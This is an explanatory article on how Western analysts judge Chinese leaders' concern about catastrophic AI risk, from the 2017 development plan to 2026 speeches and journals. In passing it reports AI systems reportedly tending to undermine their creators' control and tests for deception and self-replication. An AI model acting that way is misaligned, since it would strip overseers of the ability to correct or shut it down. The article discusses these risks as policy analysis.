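# The Western debate over how seriously China takes catastrophic AI risk

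## What the debate is about and what outsiders can see

Western officials, analysts and AI companies disagree about how seriously China's leaders take the risk that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe. The debate is mostly about whether they worry that people will lose control of the AI systems they have built. Some observers think Xi Jinping and his colleagues fear that outcome much as many Western scientists do. Others think the Chinese leadership talks about it to gain an advantage, or has more pressing worries.

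The question matters in practice because many arguments about how fast the United States should develop AI rest on a belief about China. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the US company Anthropic, proposed a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" and said it would require China's cooperation. The technology analyst Lian Jye Su responded that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms, according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026). When President Trump was asked about slowing down, he replied that the United States led China in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way, according to Chen's *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026). The Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit, describes the underlying argument, that China will build extremely capable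 AI if Americans do not, as familiar rhetoric in US government and industry. The title of Brookings' *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026) is the policy version of the question. The answer depends partly on what Chinese leaders would do if the United States held back, which depends in turn on what they fear.

### The terms

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that advanced AI causes deaths or damage on a very large scale, through misuse, accident or loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton et al., 2024) lists an "irreversible loss of human control" among the dangers of systems that pursue goals on their own. Several prominent Chinese academics co-wrote the paper, so the concept is at least known in Chinese science.

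A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. The meanings of these terms vary slightly between countries and speakers. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, defines AGI in much the usual way in Macau Post Daily's *Superintelligence development*, but he describes superintelligence as a life-like entity that would develop its own consciousness. Most Western definitions require only superior ability. A Chinese scientist who calls superintelligence remote may therefore be using a more demanding definition than an American engineer would.

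Leading Chinese companies favour open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters so that anyone can run or alter the models. *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (Zhou Li, 周, 2026) lists Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI, V4 Pro from DeepSeek and GLM-5.3 from Zhipu as recent examples. Open weights complicate arguments about control because a developer cannot recall a model that others have downloaded. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chinese developers promote such models partly on the grounds that cybersecurity teams can inspect and modify them.

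### Three senses of "serious"

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "seriously", which can mean that a government believes a risk is real, that it ranks the risk high among its priorities, or that it gives up money, speed or military advantage to address it.

Chinese leaders can be sincerely concerned about AI safety without making it a priority or committing significant resources to it. In 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. In a June study of the association, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, noted that Chinese leaders had signalled concern about AI safety, but it judged that their immediate priority was innovation for economic growth. It concluded that government support for the association probably came mainly from a wish to take part in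 global discussions. Even if the leaders' concern was entirely sincere, it would still have ranked below growth, and giving an association official support requires few resources from a large state.

Western observers disagree about China in three main ways. Some see a partner that shares the fear of losing control of AI and could cooperate on it. Others see a rival that uses safety language mainly to gain advantage and will not hold back. A third group thinks China's leaders are sincere but have different priorities, ranking growth, stability and misuse above loss of control. These groups often argue without addressing each other's point, because a quotation from Xi may be decent evidence of what he believes but almost no evidence of what China would give up to reduce the risk.

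### Who speaks for China, and with what authority

Chinese statements about AI do not all carry equal weight. Xi Jinping's carry the most, but outsiders hear few of them. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies pointed out that his richest remarks on AI used to come in study sessions of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top two dozen or so leaders, and that the public saw only summaries. In July 2026 he gave the keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai and spoke openly of loss of control (失控, *shikong*), the first time he is known to have done so about AI specifically. Such a speech puts a subject on the agenda of every official below him. The order of topics is also informative. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group observed that leaders used to put safety at the end of their remarks, but that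 this speech gave it a prominent place. It is harder to establish what Xi meant because, as Arcesati noted, "control" in Chinese AI policy may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She thought it unclear whether the leadership worries about alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match what people intend.

Decisions of the Party's Central Committee, a body of about two hundred full members, state the position of the whole leadership in very few words. In July 2024 a plenum, or full meeting, of the committee called in a single clause for oversight of AI safety. The clause appeared in a passage on public safety, after disaster relief, food and drug safety and biosafety, while concerns about AI-generated content appeared elsewhere in the text. In *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Matt Sheehan (2024) inferred from this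 placement that the drafters were thinking of large-scale threats to the public. Later texts left unclear which threats the plenum meant. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, and a later opinion article in *People's Daily*, the Central Committee's newspaper, called for research on the safety of large general-purpose models.

Ministries and regulators write the detailed texts, some of which bind companies. A binding rule is good evidence of what the state is willing to enforce. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued the country's first two AI regulations, on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Both required safety evaluations, which Sheehan explains were meant to stop the spread of politically sensitive or other harmful content. Other texts are only guidance. In 2021 an expert committee of the Ministry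 of Science and Technology asked that AI always remain under human control, and two years later Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative used nearly the same words. The ministry's text now looks like an early sign of the leadership's direction, but no outsider could have known that in 2021. More recently, a technical framework called Framework 2.0 covered catastrophic risk in more depth than earlier official documents. In an October commentary, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed to its passages on loss of human control and on terrorists obtaining knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

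Ministry texts call for caution because they reflect each ministry's job and are enforced unevenly. Channing Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, places the Ministry of State Security and the internet regulator on the side of control, and the economic planning and industry ministries on the side of speed, but concedes that the division is less clear in practice. In an interview with Alex Colville (2024) for *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, Sheehan described a habit of putting a great deal on paper and then enforcing it selectively.

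Outsiders can also read Party journals and newspapers, but analysts disagree about how much weight to give a single article. On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* under the name Qing Yuan (青原, 2026). The article warned that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports Sheehan's view that this was the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet, and also a more sceptical view, that the article reflected only the journal's view and no policy had changed. The sceptics have a point about policy, but the journal's editors would hardly print a thesis that the leadership had rejected, so the article does show that the idea has become respectable. Other outlets deserve less weight. *Global Times*,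 a Party-run newspaper, used its September coverage of the American slowdown debate largely to criticise Washington. China Daily presented Zeng Yi's warning to foreign readers in *Superintelligence development* (2026), with a note that the views were not necessarily the paper's own.

State think tanks write for officials as much as for the public. In *Chinese Assessments of AI* (Arcesati and Creemers), Rogier Creemers of Leiden University says they usually study a new technology, set out its gains and risks, and prescribe what regulators should do. Their papers are useful for guessing at coming policy, though officials may not adopt what they recommend. These layers also overlap. Yu published *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* (2026) in *Qiushi* as head of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institution under the industry ministry, so the article could be classed as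 a Party journal, think tank or ministry source.

Scientists have less formal authority but sometimes very good access. Sheehan argues that senior academics have a stronger voice in policy in China than in the US because they fill the government's advisory bodies. Gao Wen, who co-wrote a 2021 paper on the catastrophic potential of AGI, had led a Politburo study session on AI in 2018. Andrew Yao, perhaps the country's most respected computer scientist, has urged action on AI safety and has received a personal letter from Xi. The letter congratulated Yao on twenty years of work in China and is not an endorsement of his views on risk. Outsiders can learn from such contacts what the leaders have had the chance to hear. When Colville asked what the Party elite understands about AI, Sheehan answered, "we don't really know", and said that outsiders have to infer it from whom the leaders listen to.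 The scientists also disagree with each other. At the 2024 World AI Conference, Gao called AGI a distant possibility, while Yao argued for an urgent shift of research towards safety.

Of the evidence outsiders can see, company conduct reveals the least about the leadership's beliefs, because it mainly shows what the state demands and tolerates. Lee notes that Zhipu was the only Chinese firm among the original signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit, and that DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks without publishing the results. An outsider counting publications would therefore underrate the safety work in Chinese firms. They might also overrate the government's part in that work, since Lee says the rules that worry developers most concern politically sensitive content.

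Somebody in China chose to make all of this material public. Silence is hard to interpret in such a system, because leaders who are indifferent to a risk look the same from abroad as those who discuss it only in private. The same difficulty applies to AI risks other than loss of control. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan finds fear of unemployment spreading among ordinary Chinese people and policy specialists, but he qualifies his claim that it reaches high-level officials with "as best as we can tell".

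### One word for safety and security

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". English speakers usually use "safety" when talking about accidents and systems that misbehave, and "security" when talking about enemies, theft and threats to the state. One of the four main points in Xi's Shanghai speech ends with the words *anquan kekong* (安全可控), and 新华社's *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026), a commentary by the state news agency Xinhua, repeats them. If a translator writes "safe and controllable", an English reader will think of engineers who can switch off a dangerous system. "Secure and controllable" is just as correct, but it suggests a state protecting its technology from foreigners and its public from subversion.

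Analysts use context to decide whether *anquan* means "safety" or "security". Sheehan judged that when senior leaders used a similar formula in earlier years, they meant national security and sovereign control, and that the plenum clause of 2024 was closer to safety in the Western sense. Where the context is unclear, Sheehan writes "safety/security". Lee doubts that the Chinese original always makes the distinction, since an official who says *anquan* may mean the dangers of frontier models, public safety and the security of the regime all at once.

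The term *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发) in the *Qiushi* article is similarly ambiguous. It can be translated as "intelligence explosion", the technical term for AI systems improving themselves at a runaway pace, but according to jacquesthibs, some Chinese readers take it more loosely as a "burst" of intelligence. The choice affects whether the author sounds like a Western safety researcher or like someone describing a few years of rapid activity in the industry.

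### Who supplies the evidence in English

A few organisations find, translate and explain much of this material for English-speaking readers. The Carnegie Endowment's China AI Initiative, which Sheehan co-directs, combines Chinese-language sources with fieldwork. DigiChina, at Stanford University, asks specialists to comment on new documents and speeches. Interpret: China, a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, publishes translations with expert commentary. The China Media Project, which published Colville's interview, follows Chinese media and political language. Concordia AI, based in Beijing, reports on Chinese safety research and policy in a newsletter. For example, *AI Safety in China #24* summarises a report that discusses uncontrollable risks to human survival and calls for emergency procedures under the United Nations.

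The circle of Western commentators is small. Sheehan writes for Carnegie, has been interviewed by the China Media Project, has been a guest of the Center for Humane Technology and is cited as an authority in other people's posts. Arcesati has commented for both DigiChina and CSIS. Both are careful readers, but three articles that agree about Beijing's intentions may rest on one person's judgement. Selection can also skew the picture, because a newsletter about AI safety in China gives little idea of how small a share of Chinese AI policy the subject may be.

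The camps often cite the same documents, so better translation would not end the argument. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a US organisation that works on the dangers of superintelligence. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a MIRI memo, opens its list of hopeful statements with Xi's Shanghai speech. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, commenting on the same conference for DigiChina, saw the new World AI Cooperation Organization as a bid to compete with the United States over global governance and to draw developing countries onto Chinese technology. Both sides can find support in the *Qiushi* article. A few paragraphs after the warning about human survival, Qing Yuan attacks unnamed countries for imposing export controls (limits on technology sales, of which China is a main target) and for forming exclusive "small circles" outside the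 United Nations.

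## How Western assessments changed from 2017 to 2026

In July 2017, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, and Western observers drew opposite conclusions from it. The plan set targets up to 2030, when China was to be the world's "primary AI innovation center". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, cited it as proof that China threatened to overtake the United States. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018), senior military officers and AI entrepreneurs held it up as evidence that America was falling behind in the "space race" of the century. Observers in those years argued about China's ambition and capacity, and seldom asked whether its leaders might fear the technology.

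### 2017 to 2021: a bid for dominance

The specialists who translated the plan into English were more cautious. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), published within two weeks of the plan's release, contained three assessments that did not quite agree. Rogier Creemers wrote that the plan was no moonshot, because it lacked a single clear goal. He compared it to a list for Santa and thought some phrases were there only to placate rival parts of the bureaucracy. He expected the government to spend real money on it, but thought it wrong to see the plan merely as a ploy for world domination, because its drafters were largely concerned with domestic problems such as the healthcare costs of an ageing population. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster traced the plan to a science ministry that was losing influence, and found its attention to law and ethics unusually far-sighted.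 Elsa Kania put more weight on rivalry, arguing that the leadership saw AI as a core part of international competition. She pointed to the passages on military command and equipment, a subject her *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) covers at length.

Academic work over the next three years mostly supported Creemers. In 2018 Jeffrey Ding of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute listed myths about the plan, including that Chinese AI policy was monolithic and that China was winning an AI arms race. He wrote that ministries, companies, laboratories and local governments were all pursuing their own interests. Zeng (2020) went further in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, arguing that the main driving force was a struggle for resources among domestic players with economic motives. If that is right, the grand language of 2017 is poor evidence of what Xi Jinping wanted, since much of it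 helped officials win budgets.

The first prominent report of Chinese anxiety about AI was Gregory Allen's *Understanding China's AI Strategy*, published in February 2019 by the Washington think tank CNAS (2019). Allen found American commentary far from the facts as he understood them. His first conclusion was that Xi and his colleagues considered a leading position in AI critical to future military and economic power, but he also reported Chinese worry about an arms race. People can fear what rival states might do with AI without considering whether AI systems could escape human control. The report therefore shows that ambition and anxiety coexisted in Beijing, but offers little evidence about the fear of losing control of AI, which was at issue in the later debate.

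Washington paid more attention to the ambition. Schmidt proposed and then chaired the National Security Commission on AI, according to Oxford researcher Lis Siegel on the podcast Computer Says Maybe. In 2021 the commission reported that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It asked for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* links the commission to the sweeping chip controls of October 2022, partly through commission staff who went on to work on the controls.

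The commission had reasons for alarm. Chinese firms dominated the world market for facial recognition, and China published more AI research than any other country. According to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), many in the Communist Party also believed that China had caught up with the United States or passed it in key areas. A month after the export controls, the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, which showed that both the commission and the Party had overrated China's position in the kind of AI that mattered most. The commission's view regained some credibility in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as the best American ones.

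### The dispute over translation

Critics later argued that Americans had misread the wording of the plan. One complaint concerns the headline goal, which could mean that China should become "the" primary centre of AI or only "a" primary centre, because Chinese has no articles. Siegel raises this ambiguity but does not claim to settle it. Many English readers never encountered it. For example, *China's Advanced AI Research*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the goal as making China the world's leading AI power.

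The other complaint is about AGI. The plan contains the term *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), which can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". Siegel cites the researcher Carson Elmgren, who considers the first of these a mistranslation. Her own reading is similar. She notes that the term appears deep in a list of basic research topics, an unlikely place for a national goal of building human-level machines, and thinks it probably refers to mathematical models with broad uses. A participant in the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan* found this argument compelling but still thought the phrase ambiguous. Translators at CSET have also noted the ambiguity.

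The placement of the term is a good reason to doubt that China set out to build AGI in 2017. But a country that wants to be "a" leading centre of AI is still ambitious, and Kania's evidence about military use does not depend on either phrase. In 2024 an essay from the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, still presented the plan as the start of a "centralized and regimented" drive to remake the world on Beijing's terms, the picture Ding and Zeng had disputed. Even that essay mentioned people in Chinese military circles who feared that AI in nuclear decision-making could start a confrontation too fast for humans to stop.

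### 2022 to 2024: "mounting" evidence of concern

Until about 2023, Western specialists could not tell whether anyone influential in China shared the fear of an AI catastrophe. In August 2024 Sheehan concluded that evidence of shared concern was "mounting". The plenum clause of July 2024 was the most authoritative evidence, but Sheehan relied more on a series of events that began among scientists. In June 2023 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence gave a full day of its conference to the safety of frontier models. That October Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan joined Western scientists in warning of extreme risks. Xue also chaired the ministry committee that in 2021 had asked for AI to remain under human control. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and agreed on red lines that AI developers should not cross, and the chief executive of Zhipu also signed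 the agreement.

Sheehan was careful not to overstate this. He thought China's signature at the Bletchley summit of 2023 proved little, because China gave up nothing by signing and gained a place in the discussions. Leading Chinese companies had published little safety research. The leadership was at least as worried about falling behind the United States, and advisers often repeated the Party saying that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". Sheehan had his strongest evidence on what scientists believed, less on the leaders' priorities, and almost none on what they would give up for safety. He proposed judging China in future by whether Beijing created an institution for frontier safety and what powers it gave that institution.

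Others reached similar views that summer. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) reports a "clear acknowledgment" of long-term dangers among Chinese scholars and policymakers. Its evidence is uneven. The scientist Ya-Qin Zhang compared AI to uranium, as something humanity might have done better not to discover, but the official standard that appears alongside his remark calls for companies to monitor what users type, which is a censorship measure. In August, The Economist's article "Is Xi Jinping an AI doomer?" described an elite split over AI, which is a different finding from a trend. If senior people were still arguing, the warnings that Sheehan collected came from one side of an open dispute, and an outsider could not assume that side would win.

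Very little of this reached the people making American policy. Senior officials under President Biden had come to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to build it could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for lasting dominance over all rivals. Transformer notes that Axios reporters found every background conversation with Biden's top aides "came back to China". The official case for racing China reached its height in the same months that specialists grew more hopeful about Chinese attitudes. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional advisory body, recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI first.

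### 2025: growth first

DeepSeek's R1 gave the specialists a chance to see what Beijing would do when it felt technologically strong. Singer and Sheehan had found a cycle in Chinese AI policy since 2017. Leaders loosened the rules to encourage growth when they felt technologically weak, as they did after ChatGPT, and tightened control when they felt strong, as in the crackdown on technology companies from 2020 to 2022. By that pattern, R1 should have led to tighter control. But the economy was weak, and investment in Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in a year, so for the first time leaders had reasons both to tighten control and to loosen it.

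Analysts mostly saw a push for growth. The government promoted "AI+", a campaign to put AI into every industry, and local officials hurried to adopt DeepSeek's models. Some controls also tightened, with rules on labelling AI-generated content and reports that some DeepSeek staff had handed in their passports. These measures protect the Party's hold on information and valuable technology, and would make sense even for a government unaware of the risk of losing control of AI. However, Singer and Sheehan described frontier safety as "a rising concern", pointing to Xi's warning of unprecedented risks and to safety commitments by sixteen companies.

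Sheehan's 2024 test also produced a result in February 2025, when China launched CnAISDA. The Carnegie Endowment called this a significant victory for a group of Chinese advocates who had long warned about catastrophic risk, though CnAISDA's influence within China was still in doubt. The launch confirmed the trend Sheehan had described, but it did not show that China's leadership would sacrifice much for safety.

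A second group of writers attacked the idea of a race. In a June 2025 paper, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, called the story of a US–China race for global dominance a fiction promoted almost entirely by Westerners. He argued that the actual race to AGI was among American companies, in a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) makes the same case and adds that China had a strong appetite for cooperation on risks. China's lack of interest in a race and its appetite for cooperation are harder to reconcile than they seem, because a government that gives little thought to AGI has little reason to fear losing control of it.

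In October, Matthew Johnson disagreed in the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*. He argued that Beijing was combining the pursuit of AGI with the spread of everyday applications, and he cited the 2017 plan as early proof. His critics replied that he had relied on the ambiguous term without addressing its other meaning. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, presented the question as a debate between a sceptic and a believer and gave the sceptic the stronger case, especially on government policy. At the end of 2025, the prevailing expert view was that Beijing wanted useful AI throughout the economy and was not trying to build AGI.

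### 2026: two movements at once

That view still had good support in the spring. Chan (2026), a fellow at Brookings, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI. The new 140-page Five-Year Plan, released in March, did mention exploring paths to general AI, but only in less than half a sentence.

Western confidence that Chinese companies were not committed to building AGI weakened first. Thompson consulted a dozen specialists in September for *How China Thinks About AI* (2026) and reported that the certainty that China was not "AGI-pilled", or committed to building AGI, was fading. A leaked transcript had shown how committed DeepSeek's founder was to AGI, and more Chinese researchers were writing about systems that direct their own improvement. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Chinese firms took these goals more seriously than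 most people believed, though he called himself an outlier. Sheehan still held that China's political leaders, unlike Americans, did not judge each new development by whether it brought AGI closer.

Meanwhile, the official warnings became plainer. Xi spoke publicly about loss of control in July, and by September some commentators considered it settled that China took the risks seriously. In a column that Jewish World Review carried that month, Catherine Thorbecke wrote that the challenge was no longer to convince China that the risks were serious, but to persuade Chinese officials that "AI safety" was not another name for holding China back. She cited a rise of about 60 per cent in the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier safety between June 2025 and April 2026. The rise is impressive, but it is not direct evidence of what officials would give up. Sheehan's own proposals stayed small.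 In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, published in July, Sheehan (2026) recommended "AI safety in parallel", which he presented as modest but vital. Another warning from China followed in mid-November, when *Qiushi* printed its article on threats to human survival.

The two movements of 2026 could have the same cause. People who come to believe that AGI is possible have more reason both to want it and to fear it, as happened earlier at American AI companies. The evidence also fits a less hopeful account, in which Chinese companies press ahead while officials issue non-binding warnings.

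### China, its readers and Washington

Western assessments have changed since 2017 partly because China itself changed. In 2017, the Central Committee had not adopted a clause on AI safety, and CnAISDA did not exist. According to Singer and Sheehan, leaders understood AI mainly as computer vision, speech recognition and factory automation. People don't expect to lose control of such systems, so the early lack of official concern was probably real, and the later warnings reflect a change of mind among at least some senior people.

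Other shifts came from what people in the West had been able to read. Westerners have interpreted the unchanged text of the 2017 plan as proof of a bid for dominance, as a wish list and as a case study in bad translation. In January 2025 the Chinese military's newspaper ran a full-page article on whether humans could control a machine more capable than themselves. A partial English translation, with errors, appeared a year later, and a fuller one followed in *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*. Experts formed their 2025 consensus largely without the article, and Ó hÉigeartaigh had acknowledged that he could not see into China's defence sector. Few of the Americans who relied on a view of China could check it. Thompson kept meeting people in the AI industry who said "I'm not a China expert, but…" and then defended a strategy that depended on assumptions about China.

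American politics changed on its own timetable. The 2017 plan came out as a trade war was developing, which helped turn a domestic planning document into what Siegel calls a "Sputnik moment". Biden's officials feared that China would reach AGI first. Several of President Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was near, but they still spoke of a race, now to get American technology adopted worldwide. No discovery about Beijing's intentions explains that change of goal. By September 2026 some Americans wanted to slow AI development, which gave them a new reason to care about China's attitude. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged officials to raise the idea at that month's talks with Beijing.

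These three kinds of change also affect one another. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the idea of a race takes hold. A small piece of evidence for this comes from a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just after the Trump administration had published an AI Action Plan that opened with a race for "global dominance". Transformer reports that the American researcher Samm Sacks heard a Chinese participant there say the opening line had made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

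## The view that China shares the fear of losing control and can be a partner

Those who see China as a possible partner argue that an AI system nobody could shut down would endanger Chinese people as much as Americans, whichever country had built it. Influential Chinese scientists who advise the government say so in public, and since 2023 the leadership's language on human control has come close to theirs. The two governments therefore have a common interest that diplomats can build on, even while the countries compete over almost everything else.

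Rivals have acted on such an interest before. During the Cold War the United States shared technology with the Soviet Union for preventing accidental nuclear detonations, because a state may want even its adversary to have some safety equipment. Sheehan uses this example but adds that no comparable technology yet exists for AI. He also holds that such exchanges require both sides to recognise a common threat, so it matters what Chinese leaders believe.

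People who hold this view differ in how much they claim. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI in Beijing, argued in TIME in 2025 that China was taking AI safety seriously and that the United States had to do the same. Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a podcast with Tse and his colleague Kwan Yee Ng, presents international coordination as "quite possible" because the Chinese government knows the risks well. But in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast *Chinese AI*, Tse describes a Chinese AI community that thinks less about AGI timelines or runaway self-improvement than about useful applications.

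Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research underlies much of modern AI, told a Chinese vice minister in 2025 that AI safety was a promising area for global cooperation. The US senator Bernie Sanders held a panel in April 2026 on the "existential threat" of AI and the need for international cooperation, with Zeng Yi and Xue Lan among the speakers. Yoshua Bengio, another founder of the field, has signed joint statements with Chinese scientists that ask for verifiable limits on AI behaviour, so that neither side has to take the other's word. Sheehan, the most guarded of the group, thought in 2024 that recognition of a common threat was closer than a year earlier, but he called any binding agreement on frontier AI "a long shot".

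### The scientists' warnings

The earliest prominent Chinese statement of the fear of losing control of AI is a 2021 paper that Gao Wen wrote with five others and Huang Tiejun, a leading figure at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. They argued that an AGI might improve itself repeatedly until it far surpassed human intelligence, and that without sufficient countermeasures the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". They traced the danger to models that people cannot interpret, to unreliable algorithms and hardware, and to what they called the uncontrollability of consciousness.

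Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three of these scientists, finds that this list roughly matches Western ones but that much of the paper is muddled. The paper presents evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give an AGI human values, then a paragraph later calls the task extremely difficult and suggests that only a complete emulation of the brain would work. The paper is therefore good evidence that senior Chinese scientists knew the argument in 2021, but weaker evidence that they had thought hard about it.

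Andrew Yao's record is longer and more consistent. In October 2023 he founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety with Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. The group has met in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. Its early statements placed the danger mostly in the future. But in its Shanghai statement of July 2025, the group declared that some existing systems already showed the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' control, according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025). Yao signed it, as did Xue Lan and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying. At the London meeting in April 2026, the scientists turned to attacks carried out with AI. They warned that groups with little technical skill might within a year have some of the hacking methods now reserved for states, according to Tsinghua's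 Institute for AI Industry Research. Two rival governments can discuss misuse by terrorists more easily than loss of control, because neither has to accept a theory about machines with goals of their own.

Zeng Yi made the plainest appeal for restraint in an interview with a commentator for *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee. The two discuss how competition might lead to loss of control (Peng and Zeng 2026). Zeng doubts that the usual method of training models on human feedback will work for a superintelligence, calls for an international body with the power to act, and says it would be better to go a little slower and make safety solid first. The newspaper published the interview in January, six months before Xi's Shanghai speech.

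Most of the remarks Logogram collects were made in Chinese, to Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them abroad, which is good evidence that they were not meant for foreign consumption. Logogram gives more weight to the possibility that some scientists want to be seen as members of a farsighted global elite, especially those who came to the subject late and have done little work on it. The evidence on Huang is mixed. As early as 2015 he was writing about machines that might surpass the human brain, and in 2023 he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause on the largest models. He later said that the right response to a sharp spear was a stronger shield, but his academy has not produced much safety research. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that safety should advance at the same rate as capability. His laboratory has done more than Huang's academy to act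 on such concerns, testing 18 large models for signs of dangerous abilities such as deception and self-replication.

Much of what English speakers know about this work comes from Concordia AI's yearly *State of AI Safety in China* reports. The 2025 edition covers research, policy and company practice from May 2024 to June 2025, and another edition followed in July 2026. Concordia also takes part in the work it describes. Tse signed the Shanghai statement, and the organisation helped Zhou's laboratory write its framework for managing severe risks. But Concordia also publishes unwelcome results. A May 2026 entry in its *AI Safety in China* reports that safeguards against misuse were improving in the frontier models it monitors, while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

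### From the scientists to the leadership

The argument depends on these warnings having reached China's decision-makers. Chinese scientists do have access to them, but the dates don't show that the scientists passed on the warnings. Gao led his Politburo study session in 2018, three years before he published the paper. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. That July he told the World AI Conference that once AI took charge of its own training it could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". Concordia points out that Zheng had not spoken publicly on the subject before. He may have told the Politburo the same thing in April, but nobody outside the meeting knows whether he did.

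Hinton's visit to Shanghai in 2025 raises a similar problem. He met Chen Jining, the city's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo, together with Yao and the former Google head Eric Schmidt. Hinton's public speeches that week were largely about AI escaping control, so Concordia thinks he probably raised it in private too, but the official summaries do not specify which risks he and Chen discussed.

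The best-documented link between an adviser and Xi is through Xue Lan, whose ministry committee used the words about human control two years before they appeared in Xi's initiative. But a leader can adopt an adviser's phrase without accepting the reasoning behind it, and advisers can stress different things at different times. Yu Xiaohui, head of the industry ministry's research academy, warned in July 2025 that advanced AI could help people make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In *Qiushi* the following May, Yu presented AI as a strategic contest in which China had to seize its chance. A Politburo member who followed Yu's advice on both occasions would have good reason to worry about AI and also to develop it quickly.

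### What the official texts contain

The wording about human control is more specific than the leaders' older formula of "controllable" AI, and Chinese diplomats have used plainer language abroad. MIRI quotes Zhang Jun, then ambassador to the United Nations, telling the Security Council in July 2023 that mankind must keep "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". That is close to the standard Western definition of the loss-of-control problem. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* records that in 2025 the vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, called at the Security Council for AI to stay under human control at all times.

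The decision of the Third Plenum in July 2024 carries more weight than a diplomat's speech because it binds the Party at home. The official English version refers to oversight, which Sheehan translates more literally as a system of AI safety supervision and regulation. The clause matters mainly because it appears near one on biosafety, which calls for monitoring, early warning and risk prevention. An escaped pathogen spreads by itself, can come from an accident in a well-run laboratory and harms people whatever their politics. If the drafters deliberately placed AI near biosafety, they were thinking of something other than censorship. Two years later Xi called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI itself, so the comparison seems to have lasted. However, the AI clause comes directly after one about strengthening cybersecurity, so the context also supports the view that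 the drafters had hacking in mind.

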